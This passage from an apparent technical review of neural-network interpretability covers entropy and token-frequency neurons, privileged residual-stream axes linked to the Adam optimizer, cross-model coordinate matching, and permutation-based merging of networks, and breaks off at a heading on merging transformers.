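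The pattern also seems to hold under a larger change of architecture. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same block of layers several times. Most of them had their prediction and suppression neurons in the final layers, which run only once, but one, Ouro, also had them in the repeated block.

### Why lower the score of a likely token?

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token is one they suppress. For example, a neuron that makes years less likely is most active just before a year. This suppression can improve predictions when the model is too confident. If a model gives years a total probability of 90% in contexts where a year follows only 80% of the time, lowering every year's logit by 0.8 corrects the error.

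A single model also often has several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues propose that these work as an ensemble, with each neuron separately estimating whether, say, a year comes next. They suggested the same for near-duplicate neurons. They also say that late layers both promote and suppress concepts, revising a 2022 conjecture by Geva and colleagues that MLP layers build predictions by promoting them.

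*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* tested the ensemble idea on words that end in "-ing" by training probes to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used several neurons were more accurate than any single-neuron probe, and groups of prediction neurons sometimes outperformed the model's top prediction.

This is weak evidence for an ensemble, because combining several noisy signals usually improves a probe whether or not the model combines them in the same way. The probes also had an easier task than the model, since they learned to answer one yes-or-no question from labelled examples while the model had to choose among all the tokens in its vocabulary. A more direct test would remove suppression neurons one at a time and measure whether the predicted probability of the suppressed tokens moves further from their actual frequency.

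### Entropy neurons

Weight decay penalizes large weights, so Gurnee and colleagues looked closely at the neurons with the largest ones. Most of these responded to the token that marks the beginning of a text. But the neuron with the 15th-largest weights, number 945 in layer 23 (L23.945), had less variance in its logit effects than any other neuron in the model. Layer 23 is the last layer, so the neuron can affect only the logits, yet it seemed to leave them almost unchanged.

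The explanation lies in the final layer norm, which subtracts the mean of the residual-stream vector x and divides by its standard deviation:

LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Leaving it aside, every vector has the same length after this step. A neuron can therefore change the logits indirectly:

1. It adds a long vector in a direction that W_U almost ignores.
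2. The residual-stream vector becomes longer, so the layer norm divides it by a larger number.
3. The part of the vector that W_U does read shrinks, and all the logits move closer together.

Suppose the vector has length 10 and gives three tokens the logits 4, 2 and 0. A neuron then adds a perpendicular vector of length 17.3 that W_U maps to zero. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total length is now 20, so the layer norm halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0.

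| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.44 |
| After | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.83 |

Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how uncertain the prediction is. It almost doubles, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. The neuron needs large weights because it has to add a vector 1.73 times as long as the original to halve the logits.

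To test this explanation, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the activation of L23.945 at various values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the layer norm's divisor and the entropy but hardly changed the rank of the correct next token. L22.2882, a neuron in the layer before, writes in nearly the opposite direction (the cosine between the two output vectors is −0.886). Raising its activation reduced the divisor and the entropy. This is possible if the residual stream already has a large component opposite to L22.2882's output for the neuron to cancel.

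Gurnee and colleagues found an even more striking pair in one GPT-2 small model. But fixing a neuron's activation at a chosen value only shows what effects it can have, which may not be the effects it has on ordinary text. Raising an entropy neuron's activation sometimes reduced the entropy, so they suspect the true mechanism is more complicated.

### How much of the effect goes through the layer norm?

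Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out where entropy neurons write. They used singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream and measures how strongly W_U responds to each. GPT-2 small has 768 such directions, and W_U barely responds to about the last 12. Stolfo and colleagues call these the effective null space. For each neuron they computed

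ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

where the columns of V₀ are the null-space directions. A neuron that wrote in a random direction would have a ρ of about 0.125. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into the null space, so their ρ is close to 1.

They also measured the effect on ordinary text by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and recording how much the loss changed, first with the layer norm working normally (the total effect, TE) and then with its divisor frozen (the direct effect, DE). The share of the effect that goes through the divisor is 1 − DE/TE. If the loss changes by 0.010 normally and by 0.002 with the divisor frozen, the share is 80%.

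For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For entropy neurons, the share of the effect that depended on the divisor was around 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues think dropout may partly explain such differences. Of two versions of Pythia-160M, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space. If dropout does contribute, the strength of this role depends on training settings as well as architecture.

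Baroni and colleagues tested this more strongly by removing the mechanism. They replaced the layer norms' changing divisors with fixed numbers, one layer norm at a time, while fine-tuning GPT-2 models to adapt. Replacing the activation of any of three entropy neurons with its average increased the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version without layer norm. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons but did not disable them. The model without layer norm was overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, though Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the entropy neurons explains all of the overconfidence.

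Their three neurons are in OpenAI's GPT-2 medium, while L23.945 is in one of the Stanford replications. Entropy neurons therefore formed in at least two separately trained models with the same architecture. This is encouraging, but the models differed in training text as well as seed, and neither study tested whether the neurons activate on the same tokens.

### When entropy neurons are active

Stolfo and colleagues found that the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Models become very confident on repeated text, for example. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, this neuron became more active during the repeat. Holding its activation at its average from the first 100 tokens reduced the entropy by up to 70%. The increase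 in activation comes partly from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Disabling three of these heads brought the neuron's activation almost back to its level in the first 100 tokens.

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether entropy neurons also stop models from copying false statements. The researchers gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and disabled the entropy neurons in the last layer. In Phi-1.5, of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to the prompt's false claim, compared with 0.3% when they disabled random neurons. Of the answers that had been based on the model's own knowledge, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The effect is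 real but small, and it can't come from rescaling alone, because they always took the highest-scoring token, and dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which token scores highest. The switches must come from side effects on individual logits.

They also found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than most neurons, so a search for large weights, which worked in GPT-2, would miss them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But a post-trained model starts from the original's weights, so this is only weak evidence about whether models trained from different seeds share these neurons.

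### Token-frequency neurons

When the next token is hard to predict, a model can sensibly fall back on predicting each token according to how common it is. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move predictions towards or away from this unigram distribution by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. To identify these neurons, they measured the effect of replacing a neuron's activation with its average, then repeated the test while holding the logits fixed along the frequency direction. If much of the effect disappeared in the second test, the neuron had acted through token frequency.

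Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M, for example, moves predictions closer to the unigram distribution by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. It has this effect because the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) later described a small group of neurons in Pythia models that particularly affect rare tokens, some boosting them and others suppressing them.

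Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that these neurons are a by-product of something simpler. They found a single direction, d, in the space that W_U reads, for which softmax(W_U d) is close to the unigram distribution. They then split the final normalised vector into λd and a perpendicular remainder, which gives

p(token) ∝ p_unigram(token)^λ × L(token)

where L depends on the context. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, the first factor favours it by 1,000 to 1 at λ = 1, by about 32 to 1 at λ = 0.5, and not at all at λ = 0. In Llama models, λ was high at the start of a passage and fell as the context became more informative. It stayed high in Llama-3.2-1B when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens.

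Such a direction appeared in every trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia model examined, from 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters, but not in untrained models. On this account, any neuron or attention head that writes along d regulates how much the model relies on token frequency. Two networks could therefore both perform this function but spread it across quite different neurons.

### Attention-deactivation neurons

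Some neurons affect the output by controlling an attention head in a later layer. At each position, a head computes a query from the residual stream and compares it with a key from every token so far. The results become attention weights that must add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. Many heads instead put most of their attention on the first token, usually a special marker for the beginning of the text.

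This works as an off switch if the head copies almost nothing from the first token. In the GPT-2 medium model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the vector that the median head copies from it is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If A₀ is the attention on the first token, the head's output is then approximately

(1 − A₀) × (weighted average of what it copies from the other tokens)

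as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) also derives. Reducing A₀ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the output five times as large.

To find neurons that operate this switch, Gurnee and colleagues again started from the weights. They scored each pair of neuron and head by

h = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k_first

where W_Q is the matrix that produces the head's queries, k_first is the first token's key, and w_out has length 1. A positive score means that the neuron pushes the query towards the first token's key, which turns the head down. A negative score means that it turns the head up.

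They tested how the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4, L4.3594, affects a head in layer 5 by deleting only the neuron's contribution to that head's input. Where the neuron was active, this deletion reduced the head's attention to the first token and made the head's output larger, as predicted. They give five more examples of neurons that increase or decrease a head's output, all from the same model.

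Heads with this kind of off switch are common in other models. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2-7B that is mostly dormant on computer code and more active on Wikipedia text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that even models trained without the special marker concentrate attention on whichever token comes first, though slightly less strongly. These studies make it plausible that models trained from other seeds also have neurons that control this switch. But they examined heads rather than neurons, and a head's query depends on everything in the residual stream, so a model could control its heads without dedicating individual neurons to it.

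## Rotation tests in the residual stream of language models

Recurring axes are harder to predict in the residual stream than in an MLP layer, because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the stream's coordinates. Attention heads and MLP layers read from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and they write to it in the same way. We can therefore rotate the whole stream and cancel the rotation wherever a layer reads it. If R is a rotation matrix, we replace

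x by Rx, W_in by W_in Rᵀ, and W_out by R W_out

and treat the embeddings, the attention weights and the unembedding matrix similarly. Each MLP layer then receives W_in RᵀRx = W_in x, exactly as before.

Layer norm slightly complicates rotation tests because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each one its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter model with a simpler version that does neither, and it performed just as well. They then rotated the trained model's weights at random. The loss, about 3.02, changed far less than it does between seeds.

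If training were equally indifferent to the axes, single coordinates would match across seeds no better than random mixtures do.

### Coordinates that stand out

Training does seem to make some coordinates of the residual stream different from the rest. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In Elhage and colleagues' model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. These outliers would be surprising if features pointed in random directions, because each coordinate would receive only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of the magnitude of even a very large feature.

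Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with kurtosis, calculated over the coordinates of a single token's vector instead of over tokens. A vector pointing in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3. If one coordinate out of 1,024 is 20 and the rest follow a standard normal distribution, the kurtosis is about 82. The model's kurtosis was far above 3 in its own axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

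This is good evidence of a privileged basis within one network, but it doesn't show that another network has the same coordinates. An outlier with the same large value on every token doesn't affect a correlation, because correlation subtracts the mean.

### The Adam explanation

Elhage and colleagues suspected the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most language models train with Adam, which scales each weight's step separately:

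step = −η m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps in proportion to the gradient, so its steps don't depend on the choice of axes. Adam's do. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1). Adam divides each component by its own size, so it moves both weights equally. If we describe the same gradient in axes turned by 45 degrees, Adam moves equally along the two new axes, which is a different step:

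| Axes used by the optimizer | SGD step | Adam step |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (1, 0.1) | (1.41, 0) |

The table gives every step in the original axes and leaves out the learning rate and the minus sign.

To separate the stream's axes from those of the weights, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every layer. The stream's kurtosis was then almost exactly 3, but activations were as uneven as usual in the axes the weights used. When each layer had a different rotation, only slight unevenness remained. Both models performed as well as an ordinary one, so the special axes look like a side effect of training rather than something the model needs. The experiments also made rounding errors an unlikely cause and left the Adam optimizer as the leading candidate, but Elhage and colleagues did not train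 a model without Adam.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) in the residual stream rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Adam reached the same loss in about one-sixteenth as many steps, which is why few people train language models with SGD.

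Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, designed the optimizer OrthoAdam to keep Adam's speed without its preference for particular axes. It rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. They compared it with other optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

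| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which also scales each weight's step | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam matters for the causal argument because it changes little except the axes in which Adam works. But all five models also had a single normalisation scale for the whole stream and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but restored the ordinary softmax, kurtosis rose to 323. With ordinary layer norm, it was 188. In a Llama-style model, OrthoAdam alone left kurtosis at about 170 for tokens after the first, and it fell to 6.9 only when they also changed the softmax.

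Adam is therefore an important cause of the outliers, but not the only one. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) also reduced outliers with optimizers that work in rotated axes. They could instead keep Adam and remove the normalisation layers, with a few other changes to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, this second approach lowered kurtosis (on a slightly different definition) from over 600 to under 10. They suggest that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and optimizers like Adam.

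None of these experiments compared the coordinates of separately trained networks.

### Matching coordinates across twelve models

In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues tested whether language models share their axes. They used 12 models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of Llama 3.2, and one each from Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. They added a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. Mamba also has a residual stream, although it is not a transformer.

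The procedure had four steps:

1. Run each model on 627 sentences and average each coordinate's activations over the tokens of a sentence. They left out the first token, and any final punctuation or special token, because its activations were often enormous.
2. Pair each coordinate of one model with its most correlated coordinate in the other, using 60% of the sentences.
3. Measure the correlation of each pair on a different 20% of the sentences, and average over all pairs.
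4. Rotate one model's activations and repeat.

Held-out scoring is essential with so few sentences, because the best of 768 unrelated coordinates would correlate at about 0.17 by chance over the 376 sentences used for pairing. They also counted strong negative correlations as matches, but they describe Khosla and colleagues' version of the method as using signed correlations. The result for pairs of models holds whether or not negative correlations count as matches.

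De Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with its second seed. They tested each pair in both directions and at four depths. The average correlation was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The gap was 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.027, and it was positive in all 12 pairs. Across the four depths, it ranged only from 0.020 to 0.022.

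The two Pythia-160M seeds matched best, at 0.30 in the native axes, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture and training data made the models more alike overall without making their axes noticeably more alike. Random mixtures of coordinates still achieved more than nine-tenths of the native score, so two models can have much in common without sharing axes.

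### The best possible rotation

To find a ceiling for these scores, de Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that gave the best coordinate-by-coordinate match, and scored it on held-out sentences too. In their chart, this optimal score is well above the native score for every pair of models. They don't state the values for model pairs, but they do for a comparison with human brain activity, which used the same sentences:

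| Match with brain activity | Random rotation | Native axes | Optimal rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second set of sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both rows, the native axes are about a third of the way from random to optimal. De Varda and colleagues say the remaining distance is larger for pairs of models. The true optimum could be higher still, because a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 adjustable angles and they had only a few hundred sentences for fitting those angles.

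They call the axes "partially canonical", which means that they are better than arbitrary ones but far from the best available.

### When the gap appears

The gap could come from the architecture or from training. De Varda and colleagues measured it at 29 points during training in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each point, they compared two models of the same size trained with different seeds and data orders.

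Before training, the average gap was 0.003, which was not significantly different from zero. By the end of training, the average was 0.014, and the gap had grown at all five sizes, to between 0.009 and 0.017. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps.

In the four larger sizes, the native, random and optimal scores all peaked early, around steps 500 to 2,000, then fell and partly recovered, while the gap grew slowly throughout. The gap therefore does not simply follow how well the coordinates match overall. This is reasonable evidence that models acquire most of their shared axes through training, and continue to do so long after they have learned the basics of their task.

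Adam fits this timing but can't fully explain the agreement, because it doesn't determine which signals end up on the axes. De Varda and colleagues suggest that some of the agreement comes from MLP neurons. If a few neurons supply most of what a coordinate receives, it will respond to inputs similar to those the neurons respond to, so where neurons recur across models, the coordinates they feed may recur too. They did not test this explanation. Training pairs of models with OrthoAdam and checking whether the gap disappears could test Adam's role.

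### How much a gap of 0.02 shows

The gap was positive in all 12 pairs, which would be very unlikely if the true gap were zero (p = 0.0005, the lowest value this test can give for 12 pairs). But all 12 pairs include the same Pythia-160M, so an oddity of that model could affect every one of them. The training experiment reduces this concern, because four of its five sizes don't involve Pythia-160M and all ended with a positive gap.

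The gap is small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of a coordinate's variance, and a correlation of 0.25 for about 6%. The average also doesn't show how the gap is distributed across coordinates. If 3% of coordinates exceeded the rotated baseline by 0.7 and the rest did not exceed it at all, the average gap would be 0.021, and a few coordinates would have real counterparts in other models. The average would be the same if every coordinate exceeded the baseline by 0.021, but then none would have real counterparts.

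Averaging activations over each sentence may hide some matches, because a coordinate's strong response to one word is diluted when averaged with its responses to the other words. Gurnee and colleagues compared MLP neurons token by token, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

Outliers could also create a gap without any shared axes. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation 20 times that of the others. After a random rotation, it makes up about a third of the variance of every new coordinate. This lowers their correlations with all other signals by about a fifth, which is more than the drop that de Varda and colleagues found. They standardised each coordinate to the same variance, which removes the problem if they did it before rotating, as the order of their description suggests.

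I therefore think the result is good evidence that training breaks the stream's rotation symmetry in a similar way across models, but weak evidence that any particular coordinate recurs.

### Single coordinates and linguistic features

De Varda and colleagues also tested whether the native axes correspond to properties that people can name. They looked for the coordinate that best tracked each of several linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. On average, the native axes did better than rotated ones on all five groups of properties, by 0.018 to 0.054, although in some groups up to three of the 12 models showed no advantage. The optimal rotation again did far better, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. In the brain comparison, rotation lowered the match with the most reliable recording sites by 17% for one set of sentences and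 27% for the other.

A further test, by de Varda and colleagues, needs only one model. They trained linear probes to predict the linguistic properties from all of a layer's coordinates, then measured how unevenly the probes' weights were spread. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the native axes than after random rotations. A later layer could therefore recover such a property from relatively few coordinates. This might reduce interference between different kinds of information, but they did not test that. Two models could also both show this result while concentrating the same property on different coordinates.

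### A random rotation between Pythia seeds?

*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026), a forum post by an independent researcher, describes the axes of models trained from different seeds as unrelated. It summarises the experiments in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, which used nine seeds of Pythia-70m. For each comparison, McCann found the rotation R that brought one model's activations as close as possible to another's.

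Without the rotation, a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed the other seeds' activations worse than predicting the average activation would, from the second block onwards. After the rotation, it explained 85–99% of the variance. This high score may show only that the rotation aligned the overall shape of the activations, because in a control on a much smaller model, random noise with the same means and covariances as the real activations scored 94–98%. The much lower correlations between individual features after rotation are a better guide to how much the seeds share.

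McCann then asked whether R looked like a rotation drawn uniformly at random. Its distance from the identity matrix I, which would leave every coordinate in place, is

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 tr R)

where d is the number of coordinates and tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation, tr R is close to 0, so with 512 coordinates the distance should be about 32.00. The average was 31.99. The eigenvalues of R, which describe the angles through which it turns the space, also had the distribution expected of a random rotation.

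Neither result is strong evidence about shared coordinates, because two models with the same coordinates in a different order could pass both tests. If every coordinate in one model had an exact partner in the other, in shuffled order, R would be a permutation matrix. A random permutation leaves about one coordinate in place, so R's distance from the identity would be about 31.97. Its eigenvalues would be spread almost evenly around the circle, much like those of a random rotation.

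The distance from R to the nearest permutation is more informative. It would be 0 if all the coordinates matched, and about 29 if 5% of them matched exactly and the rest were randomly rotated. McCann found 29.6, which rules out widespread one-to-one matches. McCann attributes the difference between 29.6 and 32 to the search for the best permutation, which finds some agreement even in a random matrix. But chance alone should bring the distance down only to about 29.8, or to about 29.6 if the search also allowed coordinates to change sign. Without running the same search on simulated random rotations, we can't tell whether R is slightly closer to a permutation than a random rotation would be.

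Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any alignment, the directions the autoencoders use to rebuild activations had close matches across seeds, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. For 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match would typically have a cosine of about 0.16. McCann interprets this as a difference between the autoencoders' two halves, one of which aligns while the other doesn't. The directions could also be similar if the autoencoders all started from the same random weights, whatever the language models had learned.

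In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) aligned two GPT-2-sized models by the directions that determine their output. The directions they used for concepts in earlier layers were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions. Oskin also inserted 13 different fixed rotations into the residual stream over 25 training runs, and the models reached the same quality. As with Elhage and colleagues' rotated models, good performance did not depend on one particular set of axes.

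McCann and de Varda et al. agree that most of what two residual streams share does not lie along matching coordinates. They disagree only if we take McCann's claim of a uniformly random rotation literally. Such a rotation should give the native axes no advantage on average, but de Varda et al. found a small one at every Pythia size they tested, including 70 million parameters. McCann did not match single coordinates against a rotated baseline, and the tests in the post could easily miss an advantage of 0.01 or 0.02.

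## Merging networks by permuting their neurons

If two networks contain the same neurons in different orders, reordering one network's neurons to match the other's should let us average their weights. Li and colleagues suggested in 2015 that this could simplify training on several machines at once. The machines have to synchronise constantly, because averaging their weights only occasionally works badly. Researchers have since merged many pairs of networks this way, and a successful merger looks like evidence that the two networks had matching neurons.

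### Why plain averaging fails

Suppose network A has two ReLU neurons and computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x for every input. Network B is the same network with its two neurons swapped.

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Average of A and reordered B | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |

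Networks A and B compute the same function, but averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero for every input. If we first reorder B's neurons to match A's, the average is A.

To measure how badly averaging fails, researchers move in a straight line from one network's weights, θ₁, to the other's, θ₂, and record the loss L along the way. The loss barrier is the largest rise above what we would expect from the two ends:

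B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)] }

where α runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the network at α outputs (1 − 2α)²x. If the loss is the squared error and x² averages 1, the loss is 0 at both ends, 0.56 a quarter of the way along and 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1. After reordering, it is 0.

Two networks with a barrier close to zero have linear mode connectivity (a "mode" is a solution that training reaches). Garipov and colleagues found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks in 2018, according to *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026). Straight paths of low loss are much rarer unless the neurons are reordered.

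### Finding the permutation

One way to choose the new order is to match activations. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs, then pair the neurons in each layer one-to-one so that the total correlation between paired neurons' activations is as high as possible. Each layer is a separate assignment problem, so this is fast.

The other way is to match weights, which requires no data. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, looked for the reordering of network B that brings its weights as close as possible to A's. Reordering doesn't change the total size of B's weights, so this is the same as maximising

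Σ_ℓ ⟨W_ℓᴬ, P_ℓ W_ℓᴮ P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ⟩

Here W_ℓ holds the weights into layer ℓ, P_ℓ is the permutation of that layer's neurons, and ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and sums the results. The inputs and outputs keep their order.

Each permutation appears in two terms, because reordering a layer changes both its incoming and its outgoing weights. The best order for one layer therefore depends on the order of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, so no efficient method is likely to solve it in every case. Their approximate method works on one layer at a time:

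1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Pick a layer and hold the order of all the others fixed. Score each pair of neurons by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are, and solve the resulting assignment problem.
3. Repeat for the other layers, in random order, until nothing changes.

This usually takes seconds to minutes, but it can stop at an order that is not the best. A third method, the straight-through estimator, searches directly for a permutation that gives the averaged network a low loss. It produced the lowest barriers in the experiments by a small margin, but took far more computing time.

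### Merging image classifiers

Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, aligned networks layer by layer with a method closely related to soft matching, so it can also merge networks of different widths. They trained pairs of ordinary-width classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and measured test accuracy:

| Network | Originals | Plain average | Aligned average | Aligned average after retraining |
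|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 90.3%, 90.5% | 17.0% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| ResNet18 | 93.1%, 93.2% | 18.5% | 77.0% | 93.8% |

The large gain from alignment shows that the pairing matters. The retrained accuracies are much weaker evidence, because retraining also brought the plain averages back to 90.4% and 93.5%. The difference after retraining was clearer with four VGG11 networks, where the plain average reached 12.4% and the aligned average 90.9%.

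In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that, for most solutions that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reaches in sufficiently wide networks, the neurons can be reordered so that there is almost no barrier between any two solutions. They searched for suitable permutations by simulated annealing, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this removed the barrier between networks with one hidden layer. It also worked for some deeper networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, but failed for VGG and ResNet classifiers.

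They therefore also tested the conjecture indirectly, by comparing barriers between separately trained networks with barriers between copies of a single network whose neurons were randomly reordered. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two kinds of barrier changed with width and depth in very similar ways. This suggests that the conjecture holds, but two networks with quite different neurons could have the same barrier as two reordered copies, particularly where the averaged network performs no better than chance.

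Ainsworth and colleagues then found permutations that removed the barrier in harder cases. All three of their methods removed it on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they merged two ResNet20 networks without a barrier, which they describe as the first such result for ResNets, but the networks had to be 32 times the usual width. At the usual width, a barrier remained. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, weight matching and its alternatives reduced the barrier by up to 67% but did not remove it.

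They also merged two networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-100. Each network's training data had four times as many examples from one half of the categories as from the other. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with an improved method and lowered the best loss from 1.73 to 1.30. But they got a better result by scaling down one original network's scores for the categories that were overrepresented in its training data. The benefit of merging in this experiment may therefore come largely from correcting each network's bias.

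### Variance collapse

Singh and Jaggi's merged ResNets lost 16 percentage points of accuracy, while those of Ainsworth and colleagues lost almost none. Jordan and colleagues attributed the difference to a factor other than matching quality.

Before the nonlinearity, a first-layer neuron's value in the averaged network is the average of its two parents' values. If the parents have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the average has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance. Jordan and colleagues report that aligned neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.4, so 30% of the variance disappears. Later layers receive weaker signals and lose more. If each layer kept 70%, only 3% would remain after ten layers, and a network whose last layers barely vary can't distinguish between inputs. This calculation isn't exact beyond the first layer, but the measurements agree with it. Variance fell to nearly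 zero by the end of a 35-layer network on MNIST, and by more than a factor of ten in VGG and ResNet50.

The remedy, REPAIR, rescales each neuron in the merged network so that the mean and standard deviation of its activation match the averages for the neurons it was merged from. It estimates these statistics from about 5,000 training examples and doesn't change how the neurons are paired.

| Networks merged | Data | Accuracy after alignment | Accuracy after alignment and REPAIR |
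|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet20, 8 times normal width, batch norm | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet20, 8 times normal width, layer norm | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50, twice normal width | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The second and third rows explain the conflict between the earlier studies. Standard ResNets use batch norm, which rescales activations by fixed numbers after training, so the losses accumulate. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced it with layer norm, which recalculates the scale for every input.

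Merged ResNet50s were almost useless on ImageNet before REPAIR, but with the same neuron pairing they reached 56.5% accuracy after REPAIR rescaled their activations. A high barrier can therefore result from poor scaling, so it doesn't show that the neurons failed to match. The repaired ResNet50 was still about 20 points less accurate than the original networks. Because of the rescaling, it also no longer lies on the straight line between them, so it supports a weaker claim than the original conjecture.

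### How moderate correlations can be enough

The ResNet18 networks in the table had an accuracy of 95.5% before merging, and merging lowered it by less than two percentage points. But aligned neurons typically have a correlation of 0.4, which is below the 0.5 threshold that studies of GPT-2 use for universal neurons, even before subtracting a rotated baseline.

This is possible because an averaged neuron resembles each of its parents more than they resemble each other. If the parents have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the average has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each of them:

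| Correlation between the parents | Variance kept | Correlation of the average with each parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.97 |

Averaging two neurons preserves the part they share and halves the parts unique to each. Later neurons add up many of these averages, so much of what remains of the unique parts can cancel out. A merged network can therefore work well even if few of the original neurons had a close match in the other network.

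Individual pairs of neurons also vary around the typical correlation. When Jordan and colleagues displayed the aligned first-layer filters of two ResNet50s, some pairs looked almost identical, while other filters had no close match. Li and colleagues saw the same mixture in AlexNet.

### Merging transformers

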